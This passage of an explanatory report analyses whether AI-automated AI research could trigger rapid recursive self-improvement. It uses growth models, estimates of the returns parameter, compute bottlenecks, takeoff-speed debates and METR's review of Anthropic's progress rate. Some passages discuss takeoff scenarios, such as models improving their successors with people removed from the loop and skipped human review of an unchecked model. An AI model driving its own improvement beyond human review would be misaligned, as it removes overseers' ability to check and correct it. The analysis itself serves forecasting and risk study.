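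The comparison with a microphone fits systems that grade themselves by majority vote better than it fits AIDE² or the hyperagents, whose scores come from outside. AIDE²'s improvements carried over to weather forecasting, which would be surprising if it had only been amplifying its own tendencies. But Salvaggio's point about who changes the signal still holds, because people at Weco chose the tasks and wrote the scoring, and AIDE² could not detect whether those tasks had stopped being worth improving on.

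Where to draw the boundary of the self is an easier problem, because the test of recursion works for any boundary as long as everything else stays the same. A company could have two equally skilled teams each train a successor from the same starting point with the same computing power, and give one team last year's model and the other this year's. If the team with the newer model reliably produced the better successor, the newer model would be contributing more to improvement, even with people involved. To learn whether the process could run without people, the company would have to repeat the comparison with no staff on either side and let the models decide what to measure.

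## When the feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Better AI researchers could still make slower progress if the difficulty of finding further improvements rose fast enough. Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary research for decades, and a simple version of their model shows what determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

### A simple model of the loop

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of a given amount of computing power. Let E stand for all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The model assumes that

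A = Eʳ.

The exponent r, the returns parameter, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, doubling its efficiency takes four times the effort.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose that AI then takes over all of it, on a fixed number of chips. Whenever the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The effort added per unit of time is therefore proportional to A:

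dE/dt = cA = cEʳ,

where c is a constant. Dividing by E gives the growth rate of effort, cEʳ⁻¹, and efficiency grows r times as fast:

growth rate of A = rcEʳ⁻¹.

Since E always increases, this growth rate rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential.

The time each doubling takes follows from the same assumptions. To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it. The doubling therefore takes

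2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the last. With r at 1.2, it needs 1.78 times the work and takes 0.89 times as long. With r at 0.7, it needs 2.69 times the work and takes 1.35 times as long. The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
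| Third | 21.7 | 12 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 29.3 | 12 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 39.4 | 12 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Tenth | 174 | 12 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| All ten together | 53 years | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, so small differences in r eventually matter a great deal. They are hard to detect early because, even with r at 1.2, the second doubling is only about six weeks shorter than the first, and noisy measurements could easily hide that.

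When r is above 1, doubling times in the model shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, about nine years for an r of 1.2. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the model must stop applying before then.

### What the model leaves out

One reason it would stop applying is that r can change. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If these already use half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double their speed. A loop that depended mainly on such gains would grow quickly for a while and then fade.

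The model also lets any amount of research happen at once. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. The standard economic model, which Charles Jones published in 1995, allows for part of this problem:

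growth rate of A = θA^(−β)I^λ.

Here I is current research effort, θ is a constant, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. In this version, r equals λ/β, and progress still speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1−r)/r) times as long as the last, so for a given r, a lower λ makes either change more gradual. With r at 1.2, the factor is 0.94 when λ is 0.5, compared with 0.89 when λ is 1.

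The model leaves out several other things that could change its result in either direction. It holds the number of chips fixed, although companies keep buying more. It assumes that AI does all the research, although any step that still needed a person could hold up the rest (see *What would make the change sudden or gradual*). It counts AI researchers without considering how clever they are, and Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, might change very little. It also leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which may be the most serious gap.

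### Why ideas get harder to find

Researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. AI researchers have already made some easy changes that brought large gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this effect in the American economy and several industries. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) re-examine the data for the whole economy in *Estimating Idea Production*. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by 5.15% a year, or almost thirtyfold in total. Productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by only 1.41% a year, to about two and a half times its starting level. Bloom and colleagues' main estimate of r is about 0.32. If AI research had the same returns, each doubling in the simple model would take more than four times as long as the last.

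Erdil and colleagues doubt that the data can support such a precise conclusion. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that it is hard to tell whether one caused the other. A model in which research had no effect on productivity fitted the data nearly as well, and a standard test could not rule it out (p = 0.13). Since it would be strange if research had no effect, the more likely explanation is that effort was measured poorly, by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of male graduates.

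The loop can speed up even if ideas get harder to find. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more work than the last, but the AI workforce has grown by 100%. In the wider economy, higher productivity does not automatically increase the number of researchers in the same proportion. Automated AI research would differ because better software effectively enlarges the research workforce.

### Estimates of r

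The best data come from computer chess. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every change and publish the results. They converted its improvement in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into an equivalent gain in efficiency, and measured effort by the number of tests run each day. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the loop would probably fade, though the data do not exclude an r of 1.

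The estimate for Stockfish also depends heavily on the method. A common shortcut, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, gives 55% divided by 23%, or 2.4, which is almost three times the more careful estimate. The shortcut works only when efficiency and effort have both settled into steady growth, and most estimates for AI rely on that assumption or on equally strong ones.

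Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of four other kinds of software, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. Their highest estimate, 3.54, is for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They based it on a paper's remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and on the rule of thumb that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years.

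Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, is more optimistic about the returns. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and estimate that r is between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated r at 1.2, based on computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models at 1.89, again using published papers as the measure of effort. They acknowledge weaknesses in this measure, including that a count of language papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature that came from work on images. When they used OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, software efficiency had grown about threefold a year and combined inputs slightly faster, which gives an r of about 0.96. Both measures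 of effort are reasonable, but the first implies a feedback loop that speeds up and the second implies one that fades.

Tadepalli (2026) gives the newest estimate of r, 1.07, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Most earlier work measured how efficiently companies train models. Tadepalli argues that the efficiency of running them matters more, since it determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can support. The main evidence is how quickly models have come to need less computing power to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates from training to get efficiency growth of about 2.5 times a year, then derives r by comparing that with the growth in staff at leading companies, about 2.4 times a year.

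| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
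| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, by papers | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

If the first doubling took 12 months, the second would take 28 months at the bottom of Tadepalli's range and about eight months at the top.

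An r above 1 may not be enough either. In the usual model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the best researcher in the world, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that AI must also become able to do more kinds of research task, quickly enough that the tasks left to people do not limit overall progress. The parameter for this condition is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate relies on the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, covered in *How much AI research AI now does*.

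Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range. Both conditions held in 49% of them, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability, because the ranges reflect noisy and conflicting data. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations, which is more informative. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with only 24% for all the other inputs together. AI companies could therefore settle much of the argument by publishing better figures on the efficiency of their models.

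Cunningham and colleagues instead asked whether today's loop, which still includes people, already sustains its own acceleration. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They put the return to research at about 1, so a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort to keep progress from slowing, which means each point would have to increase research effort by about 15%.

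The actual gain seems to have been less than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. Even if the estimate is right and AI was no help in early 2025, the gain is only about 9% per point. To reach 15%, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point seems to be rising.

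### Whether experiments can hold the loop back

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips, which better software cannot create. Whether this stops the feedback loop depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

Two things are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, like buses and trains. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like bicycle frames and wheels. If thought and experiments are substitutes, a huge AI workforce could design its experiments carefully enough to need fewer of them. If they are complements, most of that workforce would be waiting for chips to run experiments on.

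Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how much a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. Suppose researchers become 10% more expensive relative to computing power. The company will use about 27% more computing power per researcher if the elasticity is 2.5, and will not change the mix if it is zero. The inputs are called substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

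Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how this changes the condition for acceleration when the number of chips is fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, the loop accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simple model. If the elasticity is below 1, even unlimited AI labour cannot raise research effort above a certain ceiling. Growth could then accelerate forever only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, in which case a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough to start an explosion.

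They estimated the elasticity from 27 observations, one per company per year, of the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. When they treated computing power as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, so the inputs were strong substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models, it was −0.10, which is effectively zero and would make the inputs almost perfect complements.

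The two models lead to opposite conclusions about the same events because they use different prices. Suppose that computing power becomes ten times cheaper, the largest training runs become a hundred times larger, and a company starts spending a bigger share of its research budget on computing. The first model uses the price of computing power, which has fallen. The company has bought so much more computing that its share of spending has risen, which is what happens when a company can replace people with computing. The second model uses the price of a full-size experiment, which now costs ten times as much. Spending a bigger share on something that has become more expensive suggests that the company cannot do without it.

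It is unclear which model is right. Whitfill and Wu note that if raw computing power were the right input, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. Doing so reversed the result, which favours the second model. But they had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computing at every company. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments never changes. An input that never changes will look like one that companies won't replace with anything else, so the second estimate may largely reflect the assumption.

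In the middle case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, more AI labour always helps, but less than it would if experiments grew as well. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research effort and labour for one third. Doubling the AI workforce alone would then raise research effort by only about 26%, and the loop would need an r above 3 to accelerate. Their estimates for language models and computer vision fall to 0.63 and 0.42 on this basis.

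A loop that eventually fades might still go a long way first. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which the inputs are mild complements, with an elasticity of about 0.83, and unlimited AI labour makes software progress about 30 times faster. If the two inputs start with equal weight, an elasticity of 0.5 would at most double the speed. We therefore can't tell much from the economic argument for a bottleneck about how far software progress would speed up before the bottleneck takes hold, unless someone can measure the elasticity much more precisely than Whitfill and Wu could.

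### Friction at each step

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, makes a less mathematical case against runaway growth. Lambert agrees that models are becoming central to building their successors. But recursive self-improvement also requires the loop to keep running without losing efficiency, and he expects losses to build up as companies add more agents and computing power.

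Lambert describes three sources of friction. First, agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a leading model has to do many things well at once. A lower error does not guarantee that users will find the model more helpful, and the best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together. Jaffe and Sherburn later found that the best model outperformed experts on well-defined tasks, which is consistent with Lambert's point because each task had a single score.

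Second, each additional agent helps less. A researcher may get a lot from three or four agents and something from 30 or 40, but few people could think of useful work for 300 every day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same difficulty soon, partly because similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Third, people decide who gets expensive computing power, and companies are unlikely to give agents billions of dollars' worth to use in isolation.

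In the growth model, some kinds of friction do more damage than others. Suppose mistakes and office politics waste 30% of all AI research effort every year. With r at 1.2, the first three doublings would take 17.1, 15.3 and 13.6 months instead of 12, 10.7 and 9.5. Progress would be slower, but it would still accelerate. Friction stops growth from compounding only if the share of effort lost rises as the effort grows.

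Duplication among agents could make the loop fade. Suppose that doubling the number of agents adds only 62% to their useful output, which corresponds to a λ of 0.7. An r that would have been 1.2 without duplication then falls to 0.84, and the loop fades. But people duplicate each other's work too, and estimates based on past research already include that. Lambert's argument is a reason to lower those estimates only if AI agents are harder to coordinate than people, or more alike. Copies of one model seem likely to be more alike, though they could also share results far more quickly than people.

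Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential, but what that implies depends on the measure. In the simple model, efficiency grows linearly when r is 0.5, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. On a capability index, each doubling of efficiency adds about the same number of points, so linear progress could mean that efficiency is still growing exponentially.

The main reply to the worry that experiments will limit progress is that better algorithms also let experiments run on less compute. Eth and Davidson point out that past improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. Both inputs then grow at the same rate, so whether they are complements no longer matters, and r alone again determines the outcome.

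This works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that stay the same size, but fails if each new idea must be tested at the scale of the newest model. Whitfill and Wu explain that better algorithms improve the test and the newest model equally, so a full-size test still takes the same share of a company's chips. The reply is therefore strongest for improvements that show up in small models and carry over to large ones.

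Past progress gives some reason to doubt that most improvements are like this. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that better algorithms had raised training efficiency by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. In the extreme case, the available computing power would limit how much an improved algorithm could help. A software loop on a fixed number of chips would then stop once further improvements needed more computing power than the chips could supply. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found mostly large-scale improvements because their employers kept buying more chips, which gave the researchers little reason to look for other kinds.

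## What would make the change sudden or gradual

The returns parameter determines whether each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last. People who argue about whether AI will improve "suddenly" often mean something other than this acceleration, because the word has at least three meanings.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

A "sudden" change can mean a jump in ability, where a new version can do far more than the one before, with no version in between. GPT-5.6 Sol made a small jump of this kind on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI enabled two settings. One jump doesn't have to lead to another. A system could match the best human researchers after a single training run and then take ten years to get much better.

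"Sudden" can also mean that little time passes between human-level ability and ability far beyond it, a period researchers call the takeoff. A takeoff can be short without any jumps. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. If a system got 10% better every week, no single week would look remarkable, but after a year the system would be about 142 times as good. The essay discusses a forecast by Tom Davidson, who also worked on the estimates of r. In what many people called a slow takeoff, he expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

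In the third sense, a change is sudden if it surprises people outside the laboratories, which depends on what they expected and what they can see. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast from March 2025, which tried to continue existing trends, was also too low. So progress can surprise most people without a jump, and a very rapid takeoff might not surprise the company running it.

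### The last human step

A short takeoff could come from automation that proceeds at a perfectly steady pace. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. AI takes over part of the work and does it 100 times faster, while people do the rest at their old pace. If s is the share that AI does, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/100).

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

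| Share done by AI | Days for AI's part | Days for people's part | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | about 5 times |
| 95% | 0.95 | 5 | 5.95 | about 17 times |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | about 50 times |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 times |

Automating the last 1% of the work doubles the speed, which is as much as automating the first 50% did.

Whether the change is sudden or gradual near the end therefore depends on how hard the last tasks are for AI to take over. The next table compares two cases that both start with AI doing half the work. Each year, AI takes over another ten percentage points of the work in the first case and half of the remaining work in the second.

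| Year | Ten points a year | Speed-up | Half the remainder | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 | 75% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 70% | 3.3 | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 4.8 | 93.8% | 13.9 |
| 4 | 90% | 9.2 | 96.9% | 24.4 |
| 5 | 100% | 100 | 98.4% | 39.3 |

In the first case, research speeds up less than fivefold over four years and then almost elevenfold in the fifth. In the second, it speeds up sooner but doesn't rise steeply at the end. The first case requires the last tasks to be no harder to automate than the others. The second is more realistic if the last tasks are the ones that need research taste and judgement.

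Companies have started to publish figures for s, the share of the work that AI does. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. By the formula, automating 26% of the work would make the whole only about 1.35 times as fast, even if AI did its share 100 times faster. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people supervise closely.

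The formula also assumes that people whose work AI takes over don't help with the rest. Suppose AI does 90% of the work, and ten times as many people can now share the remaining 10%. If they could divide that work perfectly, the project would already run about 53 times faster, and the final step would add less than a factor of two. In practice, they would get in each other's way, and some of the remaining decisions might need one person who understood the whole project.

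Fixed delays limit the final rise much more. Suppose a company takes a year to produce a new model: 300 days of research, 60 days for the main training run and five days for people to review the result. If AI makes the research 100 times faster, the whole process takes 68 days, which is only 5.4 times faster. Making the research 1,000 times faster would save less than three more days. The company could avoid some of the delay through improvements that need no new training run, as AIDE² did when it rewrote an agent's code. It could also shorten the run or skip the review, but without the review it would be using a model that nobody had checked.

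Since automation happens task by task, no single day would mark the start of recursive self-improvement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes this point in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but still finds it useful to speak of a stage when people are increasingly out of the process and further acceleration can be expected. He also warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when that stage arrives.

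### What could make it sudden

The rise would be steepest if many tasks depended on the same missing ability. Suppose AI can do 60% of research, and the other 40% depends on noticing when an approach has failed, which the agents in Salvaggio's example could not do. If a system learned to do this, its share would rise from 60% to 100% at once, and research would go from 2.5 times its original speed to 100 times.

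If the 40% instead depended on 40 unrelated skills, and AI learned one a month, the speed-up would rise from 2.5 to 9 over the first 30 months, then to 100 over the next ten. Needing many separate skills delays the steep rise but doesn't prevent it, unless the last few skills also take longer to learn.

A large stock of computing power would let a company use the new ability immediately. GovAI notes that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that copying AI systems that can do this work could add the equivalent of millions more. If the chips already exist, starting the copies might take hours, whereas building data centres for them would take years. However, a company's chips are rarely idle, so it would have to take them from customers or experiments, and the copies would need to run experiments too.

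Copies could also share what each one learns. *What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, argues that people overlook the collective advantages AIs have because they can be copied, distilled (used to train smaller models) and merged. If 1,000 copies each spend an hour on a different problem, they gain 1,000 hours of experience, or about half a year of one person's full-time work. If developers can combine the lessons, every copy starts the next hour with all of them. The benefit shrinks if the copies keep making the same discovery, or if combining the lessons requires a new training run.

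### What could make it gradual

Slow feedback from the real world could delay progress even if models did well on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks with internal figures from OpenAI and Google for how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time it would take a person. At an 80% success rate, these forecasts were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research is messier than a benchmark, so a jump in test scores may produce a much smaller change in research.

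A constant 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work would only postpone a takeoff. If both figures doubled at the same rate, real work would reach any given task length about five doublings later than the benchmarks suggested. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The gap was therefore widening, which is better evidence for a gradual change than the gap itself.

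Competition between companies with similarly capable models would make it harder for one of them to pull far ahead, though it would not slow the field and might speed it up. It would also make the change less likely to surprise outsiders, because several companies would have to hide similar progress even though each would have a commercial reason to release its best model.

Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed what determines how far a leader can pull ahead of its rivals. Hanson listed factors that widen the gap, such as earlier wins that help a competitor win again, and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaked information and shared standards narrow it, because rivals can copy the best design. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He focused mostly on this factor and on the advantage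 that builds up from earlier wins.

### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns tools useful for improving one another, and it keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

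Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, they demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that, besides a few key insights, most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

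Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. Better tools helped the team write and share documents, but did not improve its members' brains. An AI that improved its own thinking would be improving the designer itself. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, Yudkowsky therefore expected a single AI to become far more capable than anything around it within "weeks or hours", an event he called "foom". Hanson also expected machine intelligence to greatly speed up economic growth, but thought the improvement would come from many AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy together.

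The review checks some of their more specific predictions.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, help to create AI? | No | It looked promising | Language models did not need it |
| Would AI or computer copies of human brains come first? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |
| Could AI systems easily share what they learn? | No, because their designs would differ | Yes, because designs would converge | Most use the same basic design, and developers routinely reuse trained networks |
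| Did AI mainly need better algorithms or more computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Progress has relied on vast computing power |
| How many insights separated AI from human level? | About ten, perhaps only one or two | Many small ones | Most progress has come from many small improvements |

The prediction about computing power matters most to whether the change would be sudden. Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. If he is right, an AI that found the right algorithm could have improved enormously without more hardware. An AI that needs a data centre has less room to improve this way, and people are more likely to notice.

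The review gives Hanson a slight advantage overall. It dates from the time of GPT-4, but later developments have not reversed any row of the table. Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much AI would need the knowledge that people had built up over centuries, and the evidence on this is mixed. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, as Yudkowsky has pointed out, but language models train on a large share of everything people have written. Yet these models have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. So human knowledge was important for getting AI this far, but has not limited it to a human level.

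Yudkowsky has since argued that events went further in his direction than he had predicted, because fairly simple systems could handle many subjects. The review found no clear prediction of this in the debate. Yudkowsky has also acknowledged that AI became much more capable without improving itself, which he had not expected, and that it might therefore spend a while at interesting levels of capability before any foom. His central claim, that an AI able to redesign itself would need only hours or weeks to foom, remains untested.

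In a later restatement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expected a transition lasting roughly a decade, sometime in the next few centuries. Afterward, the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. To most people, growth becoming about 60 times faster in a decade would seem sudden. Hanson's view is gradual mainly because he expected the whole economy to change together.

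More recent opponents disagree less than Yudkowsky and Hanson did. Jane Street, a trading firm, hosted those two for an in-person debate in 2011 and planned a new panel for October 2026 (Patel, *Noam Brown*, 2026). Two of the new panelists, Ege Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, also met on Patel's podcast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%, but they agreed that both figures were high enough to require a plan.

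### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, argued that the change would be gradual. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts "a breakthrough within a small group" with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. An AI slightly less capable than an extremely intelligent one would affect economic growth and military power almost as much, so the most capable AI would arrive in a world that earlier AI had already transformed.

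A slow takeoff in this sense means that AI has large effects earlier, not that extremely capable AI comes later. Christiano's test, reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while Hanson's fifteen-year doubling time corresponds to less than 5%. Christiano still gave about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff.

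The test depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI as well as how quickly AI improves. Even if each model were only slightly better than the last, the takeoff would count as fast if extremely capable AI arrived before the earlier models had spread through the economy. In a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant suggested watching the share prices of AI companies too, since investors may anticipate large profits before output rises.

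By November 2026, shortly after joining OpenAI's board, Christiano expected a much less gradual change. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies did not slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also quotes him as saying there was "very little chance" that the transition would look smooth. World output has not come close to doubling in the past four years, so if superintelligence arrived that soon and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test.

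His argument about weaker versions has held up better than the economic prediction. Models that can do part of AI research did come before any that can do all of it, but they have followed one another so quickly that the economy has had little time to absorb them. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016.

Hanson lists leaks as something that keeps competitors close together, but Christiano has also come to see them as a danger. He worries that slowing down would be risky because a company that tried to delay a dangerous system might have it stolen. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

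### Drexler's many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) questions whether one self-improving AI would be useful in the process. He argues that as AI systems take over more of the tasks that make up AI research and development, they speed up the production of new AI systems, including ones that take over still more tasks. One system might prepare data while others design networks or test the results, and none of them would have to modify itself. Drexler calls the outcome "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that together can do any task, including developing new services.

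This account is gradual in that no single system makes a great leap, but the takeoff need not be long. Drexler thought that automated research was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that people could guide and monitor basic research from outside the central loop without slowing it down. Reviewing every result before the next experiment would add a delay each time, as in the example of the yearly model, but monitoring the work as it runs would not. He expected applications that act on the world to raise different concerns.

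Drexler also expected developers to pool experience from many copies, as a maker of self-driving cars can do with data from its fleet. Shared learning is therefore compatible with either view, since it helps one company pull ahead if it stays inside that company and helps all of them advance together if it spreads.

Drexler's description of the process has held up better than his description of the systems. AI has taken over AI research task by task, and the models that help to build a successor are usually separate from it. But Drexler thought developers would best achieve broad ability by combining systems with narrower skills, whereas leading companies use the same general model to write code, analyse results and propose experiments. This makes a jump more likely than it would be with Drexler's services, because an improvement to one model can affect all of these tasks at once.

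### How steady progress can look abrupt

Companies usually have better models than the ones they have released. Suppose a company's internal models gain two points on a capability index every month, and it releases a new one every six months. Its staff see steady progress, while everyone else sees no change for six months and then a jump of 12 points. If internal progress doubles in speed and the release schedule stays the same, the next jump is 24 points. If a company released nothing until it had automated its own research, the change could seem sudden to everyone else even if progress inside the company had been gradual.

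Missing data can also hide an acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a chart of Anthropic's models. With only the public models, one could argue that progress took a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. With recent internal models included, that explanation no longer fits, and the estimated rate of progress is about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The difference matters because a single step could come from one good idea, while a feedback loop would produce a lasting increase in the rate.

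Even a released model may do more inside the company than outside it. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies use their models with very roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. A company that can run thousands of agents on one problem will learn what its model can do long before most of its customers do. Release dates can also make progress seem faster than it is. If safety tests delay one model by several months and the next by only a few weeks, the two will come out close together even if development has not sped up.

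## How much AI research AI now does

People outside an AI company can rarely see how much of its research AI does, or how much that speeds up the research. In 2026, Anthropic published some of its own figures and let METR examine others. METR and Epoch AI also tested how well AI handles research tasks by itself.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team did not ask to try the unreleased models,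 so it relied on Anthropic's records of the models' capabilities.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They measured the pace mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
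|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
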